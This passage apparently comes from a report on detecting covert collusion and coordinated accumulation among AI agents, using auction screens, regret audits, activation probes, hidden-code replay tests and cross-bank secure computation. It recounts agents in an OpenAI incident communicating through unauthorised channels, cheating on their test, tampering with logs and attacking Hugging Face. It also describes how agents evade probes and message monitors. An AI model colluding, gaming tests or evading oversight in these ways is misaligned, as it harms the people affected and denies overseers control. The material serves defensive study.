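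A related test examines who wins close auctions. Authorities in the United States and Canada treat it as a warning sign when firms take turns winning, or when the same firm keeps winning a particular contract. Both patterns can also occur under competition, because a firm that has just won a large contract may be too busy to bid low for the next one, and the current supplier may be cheaper because it knows the work. But if firms are competing, those that narrowly win and those that narrowly lose should differ little in how much work they have recently won or how often they are the current supplier.

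Dairies around Cincinnati had agreed to let the current supplier win school milk auctions in the 1980s. Roughly 80% of narrow winners there were current suppliers, compared with about 20% of narrow losers. Elsewhere in Ohio, the figures were about 50% and 43%. The test correctly rejected the hypothesis of competition around Cincinnati and did not reject it elsewhere.

An investigator could apply the same reasoning to agents by testing whether those that narrowly won differ in other ways from those that narrowly lost. For instance, if members of a suspected group took turns buying scarce computing time, narrow winners would have won less often recently than narrow losers.

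### Machine-learning screens

Researchers can train a model to combine many warning signs of collusion instead of designing a test around one kind of cartel. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews several such attempts. García Rodríguez and colleagues compared models on known cartel cases and found that the distribution of bids and the rotation of winners could reliably separate collusive from competitive tenders. Huber and colleagues found that models trained in one country could work in others. Wallimann and colleagues calculated screens for subgroups of bidders, which helps when only some of the firms in an auction are colluding.

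The base-rate problem applies here too. If a model correctly classified 90% of both collusive and competitive tenders, and 5% of all tenders were collusive, only 32% of the tenders it flagged would be collusive.

Like the models trained on money-laundering schemes, these models learn only from known cases, in this instance cartels that have already been caught. For AI agents, such a model would be most useful for choosing which markets to examine with stronger tests.

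### When colluders learn about the test

Conley and Decarolis argue that their tests are hard to evade because a group that stopped entering together or moving the average would lose some of the benefit of coordinating. Other tests may be easier to evade.

*A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2023) identified 242 Japanese construction firms whose bids were inconsistent with competition. The auctions scored bids on both price and quality. Under competition, firms that narrowly won should have asked for similar prices to those that narrowly lost, but the 242 firms' bids did not fit that pattern. The researchers then wrote to a random subset of the 242 firms, explaining the test and its result.

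After the letters, the test no longer rejected competition for the firms that received them, but still rejected it for the others. The prices and proposal quality of the firms that received letters did not change significantly, and more of their bids were above the reserve price and so could not win. A different test still found signs of collusion. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that these firms had probably learned to hide the evidence.

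Agents could adapt in the same way, perhaps faster, if they or their developers knew which patterns a platform was looking for. An investigator could keep some tests secret or use several that are hard to pass together. The strongest tests are ones a group can pass only by giving up most of its gains from coordinating.

### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Collusion can also arise without an agreement. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020), in which pricing algorithms learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price. The algorithms ran independently, and nobody had programmed them to collude or given them a way to communicate. Economists call this tacit collusion. It can persist if each seller has learned that cutting its price raises its profit only briefly, because rivals then cut their prices too and it ends up earning less.

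Neither matching behaviour nor a search for messages would settle whether sellers were colluding. One possible audit measures regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned by consistently charging a different price while its rivals' prices stayed the same. A seller that is competing and learning well should eventually have little regret, because it would have switched to the better price.

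Suppose two sellers both charge $10, and each sells 50 items a day. If either cut its price to $9, it would sell 90 that day. Whether the higher price is suspicious depends on what each item costs the seller:

| Cost per item | Daily profit at $10 | Daily profit at $9 | Regret from charging $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.00 | $200 | $270 | $70 |
| $7.75 | $112.50 | $112.50 | None |
| $8.50 | $75 | $45 | None |

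If the cost is $6, the seller is giving up $70 a day, and an auditor should ask why. The seller may expect retaliation, or the two sellers may have the same controller. If the cost is $8.50, a competitive seller would also charge $10. The auditor therefore needs to know the seller's prices, its costs or at least their plausible range, and how much it would have sold at other prices. The algorithm's experiments with prices may provide some of that information.

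High regret doesn't prove collusion, because a badly designed algorithm might never find the more profitable price. The missing-bids test uses similar reasoning, but it doesn't require knowing a firm's costs in the extreme case where a higher bid would win just as often. The Japanese rebids also show a form of regret. Among auctions where the two lowest first bids were within 5% of each other, Kawai and Nakabayashi calculated that the second-lowest firm won 1.4% of the time but could have won about 31% of the time by lowering its second bid by 2%.

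According to Idowu and colleagues, Keppo and colleagues (2025) found that language-model agents colluded less when there were more of them and when they used different algorithms. This is somewhat reassuring for large, open markets, but less so if most of the agents use the same model.

### Anti-cartel measures for agents

Even convincing statistics may not be enough to act on. Chassang and Kawai note that suspicious bidding alone often provides no grounds for legal action in the United States, where price-fixing agreements are illegal but tacit collusion is not. The most important source of usable evidence there is leniency for cartel members who come forward. Idowu and colleagues consider how leniency and other measures against human cartels might apply to AI agents.

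Leniency works because cartel members want profit for themselves, so each worries that another will confess first. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving immunity to the first agent that leaves a collusive arrangement and hands over its records, with smaller rewards for later reports. They describe a version by Banerjee (2023) for pricing algorithms. If one seller cuts its price and its rivals retaliate by cutting theirs, the scheme tops up the first seller's revenue. Retaliation then no longer deters sellers from cutting prices, so in theory competition returns without the scheme paying anything.

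An agent can confess only if it can recognise that it is colluding, and algorithms that learned to collude by trial and error may be unable to. Agents might also collude and confess repeatedly to collect the rewards, or make false reports about competitors, so someone would have to verify each report.

More fundamentally, leniency may not work against coordinated accumulation. If the agents all pursue the same outcome, none gains by reporting the others, and a single controller has no reason to report itself. The owners have separate interests, but they cannot report something they don't know about. A platform could instead reward owners for allowing an audit of their agents' records.

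Monitoring would require platforms to log agents' messages, actions such as bids and payments, and what agents write to shared or persistent memory. Idowu and colleagues suggest combining automatic alerts with random audits, so that agents cannot behave well only when they expect scrutiny. An auditor could replay past interactions with some communication removed to see whether the coordination persists. But in a new kind of market, people may not know what competitive behaviour looks like, which makes it hard to set a threshold for alerts.

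Sanctions could reduce an agent's reward during training, disable some of its tools, or exclude it from a market. In simulations by Chica and colleagues (2024), a large enough penalty for charging more than the market average almost eliminated collusion between pricing algorithms. This penalty may be less effective if every seller already charges the same high price, because none would be above the average.

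Outside a simulation, a developer can evade a ban by copying the banned agent, changing it slightly and registering it under a new name. Penalising the owner avoids this problem, but could be unfair if the owner could not have known what the agent was doing. Idowu and colleagues also warn that harsh penalties could discourage agents from cooperating in useful ways.

Changing the market may be easier than proving who colluded. Chassang and Kawai report that when Japan's transport ministry began scoring proposals on quality as well as price, prices fell in auctions where competition alone should have made them rise. The scores were partly subjective, so cartels could no longer be sure that their chosen member would win. Hiding losing bids also makes it harder for cartel members to check whether others kept to an agreement. A platform could hide these bids from other agents but keep records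 of them for investigators.

### Which groups would affect a market

Suppose 10,000 agents each enter 0.5% of the auctions for computing time. A group of 200 agents agrees never to bid against one another, so exactly one member enters each auction. Each member still enters 0.5% of the auctions, like every other agent. If the 200 agents acted independently, exactly one would enter an auction about 37% of the time, and the chance of this happening in ten auctions in a row would be about 1 in 20,000.

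A version of the participation test could therefore expose these 200 agents after ten auctions, even though no agent looks unusual on its own and none has paid or messaged another in the market. But the investigator would have to choose the 200 agents in advance, because a search through all possible groups would again find many that fit by chance.

The group would also have to be large enough in some market to influence prices or who wins. In the running example, 2,000 agents accumulate $500,000 a month. If they spend it in a market with monthly sales of $1 billion, they account for 0.05% of sales and probably have no visible effect. In a market with monthly sales of $5 million, they would account for 10%, which could raise the price of a scarce asset. A price rise alone would not show coordination, because independent agents might all have wanted the asset.

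Many purchases don't produce the data these tests need. Procurement auctions are unusually informative because they recur and often leave a record of the losing bids. When an agent buys from a shop at a listed price, there are no losing bids to compare, and the shop's records don't show which other agents chose not to buy.

If the agents only hold back $250 a month each from ordinary earnings, an outcome test may find nothing. They could pay normal prices, compete honestly for every contract and sell at market rates. A collusion screen would correctly classify these markets as competitive, while the agents together would still have $500,000 more each month.

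## Reading agents' messages and internal activity

Even if the 2,000 agents leave no trace in any market, something must cause each of them to hold back $250. A bank sees only the resulting payments and balance. The company that runs the agent may also have a record of what the agent read and wrote before deciding, and could examine the computation behind the decision.

### What providers and platforms can see

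An agent platform, which supplies the software and tools an agent uses, can keep transcripts of the agent's instructions, messages and notes. It can also log the agent's tool calls, which are requests to do something outside the model, such as make a payment. Suppose an agent collects $1,000 for its owner, deposits $750 in the owner's account and reports that the customer paid $750. The owner's bank statement would match the report, but the platform's log would show the $1,000 collected and the $750 deposited. The platform could therefore detect the diversion without comparing the agent with any others.

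A model provider runs the language model on its servers, so it can also read the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers train small classifiers called probes to recognise properties such as deception from these numbers.

Only the party running a model can read its activations. A platform that rents access to a closed model over the internet receives only text. If an owner runs a downloaded model on their own hardware, no provider sees the text or the activations.

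### What monitoring saw in the Hugging Face incident

The main real-world case of unsanctioned coordination among agents comes from OpenAI's research systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate during cybersecurity tests, and many then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models used unauthorised channels and were running with reduced safeguards.

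METR counted about 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents developed a way to cheat on their test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. They shared a goal that nobody at OpenAI had set, although it concerned test results rather than money.

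According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, but the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company discovered on July 20, more than three weeks later, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. By then Hugging Face had already disclosed it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

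Only later investigation revealed the scale of the coordination. Two METR staff and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, although Redwood Research's version of the report (2026) lists dates from June 26. The evidence about what monitoring showed in the weeks before July 7 therefore comes mostly from OpenAI's own account.

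OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have detected the incident. CyberScoop reports that the company later ran its automatic review system on a set of the agents' runs and found that the system would have flagged them. This is some evidence about how many harmful runs the system catches, but it doesn't show how many harmless runs it would also flag. The company now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it.

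The agents also tried to tamper with logs, so a monitor needs copies that agents cannot alter. In this case one company ran all the agents and controlled the systems they ran on, yet it still took weeks to establish what they had done. Agents that belong to unrelated owners would be harder to investigate.

### When words and actions disagree

Investigators who read the messages may find that agents discuss collusion without acting on it, or gain from coordination that their messages don't reveal. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured both in *COLOSSEUM*. Their agents shared a task, such as assigning software work, transferring hospital patients or scheduling meetings, and discussed it before choosing their actions. In some runs, the researchers gave two agents a private channel.

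Nakamura and colleagues judged the actions by calculating each agent's regret, as in audits of pricing algorithms. Regret here is how many more points an agent could have gained. They measured the colluding pair's advantage by subtracting the pair's average regret from the other agents' average. If each colluder could have gained one more point and each of the others four more, the advantage would be three. To judge the messages, they had a language model rate them for collusion from 0 to 5.

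They compared runs with and without the private channel for 19 models:

| Change after adding the private channel | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Models in which the pair's advantage rose | 11 | 15 |
| Models in which the collusion rating rose by at least one point | 2 | 15 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models show some tendency to collude without being told to. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, which is weak evidence for this. If the channel made no difference, the advantage would still rise by chance in about half of the models, and in 11 or more about a third of the time. The channel also gave the pair more opportunity to communicate, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this from the effect of secrecy.

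For monitoring, the more useful finding is that agents' words and actions didn't always match. Across models, changes in the collusion rating had only a weak negative correlation with changes in the pair's advantage. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but often didn't act collusively, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". A monitor that reads only messages could flag these agents and miss a pair that gained an advantage without discussing collusion.

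Colluders in the hospital task did better when one of them controlled shared resources, so a platform with a limited budget might first monitor agents with that control. In coordinated accumulation, these could be the agents whose accounts collect money from others.

The regret measure requires knowing which agents belong to the group and what every alternative action would have earned. A platform might know both in a fixed task, but it would rarely know how much 2,000 agents could have earned for owners in different lines of business.

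### Testing for a hidden code

Reading messages also fails if agents hide instructions in them. Two sellers could agree that a remark beginning with S means "hold your price" and one beginning with L means "lower it". Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, proposes testing how the recipient reacts to such a remark:

1. Rewrite a logged message so that its meaning stays the same but its wording changes.
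2. Replay the recipient's recorded prompt several times with each version, and compare how often it raises, holds or lowers its price or withdraws its offer.
3. Do the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the model that has the recipient's role and the public history but not its private instructions or notes.
4. Subtract the outsider's change in behaviour from the recipient's.

The change in behaviour is half the sum of the absolute differences in how often the agent takes each action. Suppose the recipient holds its price in 90% of replays of the original message and lowers it in 10%. With the rewritten message, it holds in 40% and lowers in 60%. The recipient's change is 0.5. If the outsider's is 0.05, the gap is 0.45. Denamganaï also corrects for random variation by replaying the unchanged message twice and subtracting the difference between the two sets of replies.

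He tested this in simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers, and ran ten markets in each of five conditions. The gap was 0.59 when two sellers shared the first-letter code. When the sender also stated an intention in plain words, the gap was 0.48 if the words agreed with the code and 0.53 if they contradicted it. In the three conditions without a code, the gap was between −0.10 and −0.01.

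A language model that read only the sender's messages found no collusion in any of the 50 markets. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets where nobody was colluding, because other sellers were openly discussing minimum prices.

However, the experiment used a code that rewriting was almost certain to destroy, and a script wrote the sender's messages. The test cannot detect a code that depends on what an agent chooses to discuss, because rewriting preserves the topic. It also detects nothing when agents share an incentive but send neutral messages. If training had taught every copy of a model the same code, the outsider would react to it too, which would shrink the gap. This could matter if most of a group's members run on one popular model.

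### Combining readings from several agents

Probes might detect coordination that agents never express in readable text. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* introduces NARCBench, a set of tests. In its basic version, four agents discuss a decision and vote. In half the runs, two of them have secret instructions to steer the vote and a private channel for planning. The researchers trained probes on 50 of these scenarios and tried them on different tasks, using four models that anyone can download.

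They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In one task, a blackjack player signalled the card count to a partner through casual conversation, using a new code for each set of hands. The best method for each model reached an AUROC of at least 0.99. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and a few examples, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs.

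Results were worse on six other kinds of task, including sabotaging code reviews and manipulating share prices. With a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1% of honest runs, the best method caught only 38% of colluding runs.

That method, called Deception Split, assumes that exactly two of the four agents are colluding. It subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* adapts a rule that doesn't need to know the group's size:

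1. Record the model's activations as each agent finishes a message, and measure how far they point in the direction that the probe associates with collusion.
2. Rescale these scores so that honest messages average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.
3. Sort the n agents from the highest score to the lowest.
4. For each group size k, take the average score of the top k agents, subtract the average of the rest, and divide by √(1/k + 1/(n − k)). The division allows for the greater chance variation in small groups' averages.
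5. Use the largest result as the group score. The agents that produced it are the suspects, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold set on honest runs.

Suppose five agents score 3.0, 2.6, 0.4, 0.0 and −0.5:

| Suspects | Their average | Average of the rest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 3.00 | 0.63 | 2.12 |
| Top 2 | 2.80 | −0.03 | 3.10 |
| Top 3 | 2.00 | −0.25 | 2.46 |
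| Top 4 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 1.79 |

The group score is 3.10, and the suspects are the first two agents.

This rule compares agents with one another, so it would miss a goal they all share. If training had given all five the same hidden goal and each scored 3, every result in the table would be zero.

The rule also stops working in a large population. Among a million honest agents with normally distributed scores, splitting them near the middle would give the highest group score, about 800, and make half a million agents suspects. Two thousand colluders with an average score of 10 would have a group score of only about 447, so the rule would still name roughly half the population. Higher criticism, which counts how many scores exceed each threshold, would work better at this scale.

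### What the probes detect

A probe can score well in an experiment without recognising a decision to collude. In the NARCBench scenarios, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* tests for this by adding honest groups that resemble colluders:

- Some agents have an honest reason to coordinate and a private channel in which to do it.
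- Others receive the colluders' instruction with an added sentence stating that they have declined.
- Others have a preference for the colluders' option that they can disclose openly.
- In some groups, the chair openly presses everyone towards that option because of its cost.

The main experiment used committees of three to eight agents, all running on the same model. It included 1,900 honest runs and 1,000 attempts at collusion, 412 of which succeeded. A probe trained by NARCBench's method could not distinguish colluders from agents that had declined to collude (AUROC 0.46). The researchers also rebuilt another published detector, which flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of agents that had declined.

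A probe trained with these honest groups as counterexamples did much better, catching 86% of attempts with false alarms in 1% of honest runs. But it too relied mainly on the instruction. When the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the agents' context and rescored the same public messages, the AUROC for distinguishing colluders from decliners fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

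Timing can also inflate a detector's results. A detector given the final vote can flag any group in which someone voted for the colluders' option. This rule alone reaches an AUROC of 0.99, but it detects nothing before the vote. A detector for accumulation could have the same flaw if its developers tested it on records that already showed the missing money.

Probes may also seem better than message monitors because the messages contain little evidence. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's option before the vote. The researchers built a classifier that took as input the option each agent had publicly supported in each round, and it caught only 5% of attempts.

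To look for the decision to collude, the researchers gave agents the same invitation and let each one choose. They trained a probe to separate agents that joined from those that refused. The probe could still distinguish the two groups after the researchers removed the instruction, with an AUROC of 0.73. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 45% of collusion attempts.

### Goals that come from training

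The experiment closest to accumulation without an owner's knowledge trained the goal into the model. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on colluders' replies and another on honest agents' replies, then gave both the same honest instructions. The probe that had relied on instructions distinguished agents running on the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, so it could detect something other than an instruction.

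However, its alarm threshold did not carry over. It flagged every run with the hidden goal but also 21% of runs with the honest copy and 28% of those with the original model. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of runs with the hidden goal. Both probes may also have responded to some trace of the training replies rather than to the goal.

Collusion may also look different inside the model when agents haven't been told to collude. NARCBench examined 480 rounds in which two agents judged each other's work, although a software bug kept the agents from sharing enough of it to judge properly. It classed 229 rounds as collusive. Three of its five detection methods did no better than guessing, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73. The agents mentioned collusion in their stated reasons in only two of the 229 rounds, and some may have judged badly rather than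 colluded.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* reports a test of a probe on other runs from the same line of experiments. The agents in these runs discussed the collusion openly, but the probe again did no better than guessing, while a classifier that only counted words reached 0.89. A provider that could read both messages and activations would have reason to use both.

Agents might also try to avoid detection. The share of attempts the monitor caught fell from 87% to 71% when the researchers warned agents about it, and to 55% when they also told colluders to evade it. Resetting the alarm threshold recovered much of the loss. The researchers only instructed these agents to evade the probe, and training them against it might have a larger effect.

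### From a committee to a million accounts

These experiments involve a few agents working on a known task. In the running example, 2,000 members are spread among a million agents with different tasks. For a rough idea of what this does to precision, suppose the rates measured for whole committees applied to each agent separately:

| Probe | False-alarm rate | Members flagged | Honest agents flagged | Precision |
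|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with honest groups that resemble colluders | 1% | 1,720 | 9,980 | 15% |
| Same probe, stricter threshold | 0.1% | 1,400 | 998 | 58% |
| Trained on free choices | 1% | 900 | 9,980 | 8% |
| Same probe, stricter threshold | 0.1% | 480 | 998 | 32% |

Real results would probably be worse. Moving the first probe between committee votes and code reviews raised its false-alarm rate from the intended 1% to between 2.5% and 4%, and agents in commerce do far more varied work. At 4%, about 40,000 honest agents would trigger an alarm.

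Repeated checks would provide more evidence but also more chances for a false alarm. If an honest agent had a 1% chance of triggering an alarm each month, independently of other months, it would have a 47% chance of triggering at least one in 64 months. The NARCBench paper describes a way to limit false alarms. Each month, the monitor converts an agent's score into a number that averages at most 1 for honest agents, whatever happened in earlier months. It then multiplies the monthly numbers together. For an honest agent, the chance that this product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

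If a member's number were 1.5 every month, its product would pass 100 after 12 months. But with a million agents, a limit of 100 could flag about 10,000 honest ones. Raising the limit to a million would reduce the expected number of honest agents flagged to at most one, but the member would take 35 months to reach it. The method also requires an accurate model of honest scores, and the researchers have not yet tested it at scale.

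Testing for a hidden code requires a suspected sender and recipient. A platform could not test every pair among a million agents, so it would have to start with pairs that exchange messages or read the same pages. This approach might miss indirect communication, such as a code in payment amounts.

Members could also use different providers, none of which would see the whole group. A group could plan on a self-hosted model and send the other agents only ordinary requests, such as a request to buy data from a particular supplier. Those agents would have no collusive goal, so their activations might look entirely honest. The platform's logs could still show that many agents received similar requests, but a popular supplier's advertising could produce the same pattern.

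### The cost of screening

Reading all the agents' transcripts would be expensive. Suppose each of the million agents processes 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and a monitoring model costs $0.10 per million tokens. Monitoring would then cost $300,000 a month, while the group accumulates $500,000.

Reading the transcripts of a random 1% of agents would cost only $3,000, and the sample would include about 20 members of the group. If they wrote openly about the plan, one clear transcript could be enough to start an investigation. Random sampling could therefore detect a careless group, but it would do little to detect one that hides its plan.

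Replaying decisions costs more per message. In 30 of Denamganaï's markets, testing 160 messages took 7,360 replies, or 46 per message. Testing 40 messages from each of 10,000 pairs would take 18.4 million replies. At a tenth of a cent per reply, this would cost $18,400, which a platform might accept if it already had good reason to suspect those pairs.

Probes add little computation because the model has already calculated the activations, and a probe only takes a weighted sum of some of them. Storing the activations is more demanding. The activations from *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* take up about 120 gigabytes for several thousand simulated discussions. A provider could store only the probe's scores, but it would then have to run the model again to apply a better probe to old activity.

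### The privacy of principals

A delegated agent's transcripts may contain its owner's bank details, medical appointments, business plans and private messages. They also include messages from people who deal with the agent but never agreed to the provider's terms.

A provider could limit the intrusion by calculating scores automatically and letting staff read transcripts only after a group-level alarm, starting with the tool calls that moved money. Even so, with the first probe in the table, a 1% false-alarm rate would expose about 9,980 honest owners' records to find 1,720 members. The scores themselves are also sensitive, because a bank or an employer might treat a high one as evidence of fraud.

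Owners who don't know that their agents are diverting money would benefit from monitoring, and many might agree to it. A business might still refuse if its agent handles clients' confidential records, and could move to a self-hosted model. Consent is also harder to obtain for a test of coordination than for an audit of one agent, because the provider also needs the records of the other agents that agent dealt with, and their owners may have refused.

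## Combining records across institutions and adding up holdings by law

A provider that reads its own agents' messages learns little about agents in the same group that run on another company's servers. Banks have the same problem, because each sees only its own customers' accounts. In 2021 this contributed to losses of more than $10 billion at banks that had dealt with a single investor.

### Archegos and its banks

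The investor was Archegos Capital Management, which managed the wealth of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It bet on a handful of companies through total return swaps. In such a swap, the bank pays the client if the shares rise, the client pays the bank if they fall, and the bank usually buys the shares to protect itself. The client puts down only a deposit, called margin. With a margin of 20%, $100 million supports a position of $500 million. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the bank's directors commissioned from a law firm, explains that Credit Suisse had cut Archegos's standard margin on swaps to 7.5%. At that rate, the same $100 million supports a position of about $1.3 billion.

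Archegos took similar positions at several banks, and none of them knew its total position, according to *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), an analysis by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC, CFTC and DOJ Charge Archegos and Principals* reports at least ten counterparties. On 25 March 2021, Archegos told its brokers that its positions came to $120 billion, against $9–10 billion of its own money. Credit Suisse had about $21 billion of those positions on its books that month. When the shares fell, Archegos could not pay, and its banks sold the same shares at the same time. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion, Nomura $2.9 billion, UBS and Morgan Stanley $0.9 billion each, and Mitsubishi UFJ $0.3 billion.

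The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2022), gave a higher peak of $160 billion, up from $10 billion a year earlier. It alleged that Archegos had repeatedly misled its banks about its positions. A New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024.

Combined records would have revealed Archegos's build-up. EU law requires banks to report their derivatives to central databases, and ESMA used these reports to reconstruct Archegos's positions. Its exposure to banks in the European Economic Area rose by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March 2021. A week before the default, its position in one company exceeded 3% of the shares available for trading, even though the reports covered only some of its banks. But ESMA did this after the default, when it knew whose positions to add up. *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* (2022), an article on Risk.net, notes that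 only supervisors could see the combined reports, and that banks' risk officers doubted the reports would prevent a repeat.

Better information might not have been enough. Credit Suisse's credit-risk staff had figures from Archegos showing that it held the same concentrated positions at other banks. An analyst raised this in February 2021, but the department did not insist on learning the full extent of those positions.

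The Archegos case is a weaker precedent for agents than it first appears. Archegos had one name, so a supervisor with every bank's records could have found its total position by searching for that name. If 2,000 agents with separate owners bought shares in one company, a search by name would show 2,000 small investors. Archegos also looked alarming from Credit Suisse's records alone, because its swap positions there were about four times those of the next-largest client and it had exceeded the bank's risk limits for most of a year. A group of agents whose accounts all look ordinary would be harder to find, even with every record in one place.

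### What combining adds when no account stands out

Suppose the million accounts in the running example are spread evenly over 20 banks, with 50,000 accounts and 100 members of the group at each. After 16 months, each bank would find about 83 accounts with a combined score above 3, compared with about 67 expected by chance. That excess is 1.9 standard errors, too weak for any bank to act on. Adding the 20 counts together gives an excess of 8.6 standard errors, the same as an analyst with all the accounts would find.

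Each bank has to share only one number to get this result. No customer's name or payment records leave the bank, so learning that a group probably exists could involve very little loss of privacy.

However, sharing counts does nothing to identify the members, and any error that the banks' baselines have in common would add up too.

Other evidence requires more than counts. The banks would have to match payments from different institutions to find a common holder, and compare individual accounts across banks to find agents whose accounts rise and fall together. Several techniques aim to let the banks do this without sharing their records with one another.

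### Adding up secrets

The simplest approach is a shared risk score, like the one the BIS Innovation Hub tested in Project Hertha, but the payment system's operator still has to see the payments.

Secure computation lets banks calculate a result together without any of them, or an operator, seeing the inputs. Suppose customers of three banks paid the same company $180,000, $170,000 and $150,000 last month. The banks want the total but regard their own figures as confidential. They can find it as follows, working in thousands of dollars and keeping only the last three digits of every sum:

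1. Each bank splits its figure into three numbers, called shares. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that the last three digits of their sum equal its figure. Bank A, for example, splits 180 into 412, 903 and 865, which add up to 2,180.
2. Each bank keeps one share and sends one to each of the other banks.
3. Each bank adds up the three shares it now holds and announces the last three digits.
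4. The banks add up the three announced numbers. The last three digits are the total.

| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Last three digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A's figure | 412 | 903 | 865 | 180 |
| Bank B's figure | 627 | 318 | 225 | 170 |
| Bank C's figure | 88 | 541 | 521 | 150 |
| Announced | 127 | 762 | 611 | 500 |

The total is $500,000. Bank B has seen only one of A's shares, 903, which is equally likely whatever A's figure was. If B and C worked together, they could deduce A's figure, but they could do that anyway by subtracting their own figures from the total. With 20 banks, two that worked together would learn only the combined figure for the other 18.

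The banks would have to repeat this for every company their customers pay, and many ordinary businesses receive $500,000 a month. A more elaborate version reveals only whether a total exceeds a threshold. Neither version protects against a bank that enters a false figure or leaves out payments.

Private set intersection finds the entries that two lists have in common. In one common design, each bank scrambles its account numbers with a secret key, and the other bank then scrambles them again with its own. The order of the keys doesn't affect the result, so an account number on both lists ends up as the same scrambled value, and the rest remain unreadable. Comparing customer lists would miss a group whose members each use only one bank. Comparing the accounts that high-scoring customers pay might reveal a common collector, but also unrelated businesses that many people pay, such as supermarkets.

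In federated learning, each bank trains a model on its own records and shares only the changes to the model, which a central server combines. All the banks can then recognise a pattern that one of them has already seen. But each bank still applies the model only to its own data, so it wouldn't learn that its customers' payments end up in the same place as those of another bank's customers.

Banks can also add random noise to their records before sharing them, a technique called local differential privacy. This hides small individual payments much better than it hides a pool of them. If the noise on each payment had a standard deviation of $1,000, nobody could tell whether a given customer had paid $250 or nothing, but the noisy records of 2,000 payments of $250 to one holder would add up to $500,000, give or take about $45,000.

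### Project Aurora's comparison

BIS's *Project Aurora* (2023), an earlier project from the same Innovation Hub, measured how much launderers' chances of escaping detection depend on who can see the payments. The team generated artificial payments with money-laundering schemes hidden in them. According to BIS's *Project Aurora Phase 2*, the data covered more than 155,000 accounts at 29 institutions in six countries.

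The team compared fixed rules, of the kind many banks use, with several machine-learning models. The best of these with a broad view of the data was a graph neural network, which also learns from the links between accounts. They then repeated the test with privacy techniques. The table compares each arrangement with fixed rules applied by institutions on their own:

| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms |
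|---|---|---|
| Each institution alone, fixed rules | Up to 25% | – |
| Each institution alone, machine learning | More than twice as many | About 40% |
| Payments from all countries together, graph network | About 80% | Over 75% |
| One encrypted pool per country | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| One encrypted pool for all countries | About 75% | 80% |
| One encrypted pool per country, federated learning between countries | About 70% | Over 75% |
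| No pool, federated learning between institutions | Slightly below 70% | 40% |

The BIS's headline result is that joint analysis with privacy techniques can find three times as many launderers as fixed rules, 75% compared with 25%. The joint analysis also used machine learning, however. Machine learning without any sharing already found more than twice as many launderers as the rules, which suggests that more than half of the improvement came from better models.

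The gain from sharing still looks substantial, particularly for mapping whole networks. Institutions working alone found some of the accounts in a scheme but could not see how they were connected. Federated learning without a pool improved this only a little, and it reduced false alarms by 40%, no more than machine learning had achieved inside each institution. The exact size of the gains is uncertain because, according to the report's summary, two of the arrangements found only about twice as many launderers as the rules did, which is less than the report's percentages imply.

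To protect privacy, the team first tried to encrypt all the data with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stay encrypted. The encrypted payments were too large to process, even with up to 70 gigabytes of memory, so the team encrypted only account identifiers and other personal details, and added noise to the payments. They did not test secure computation or private set intersection.

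As with Hertha, the best models were trained on labelled examples of launderers, and every scheme moved money between accounts, so the results may not apply to groups of agents.

### Schemes that banks use

Institutions in several countries already share information about customers, mostly after something has looked wrong.

In the United States, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 protects financial institutions from liability when they share information about customers to identify possible money laundering or terrorist activity. Participation is voluntary, and an institution must first notify FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit. The provision allows two banks to compare what they know about a customer, but one of them needs a reason to ask.

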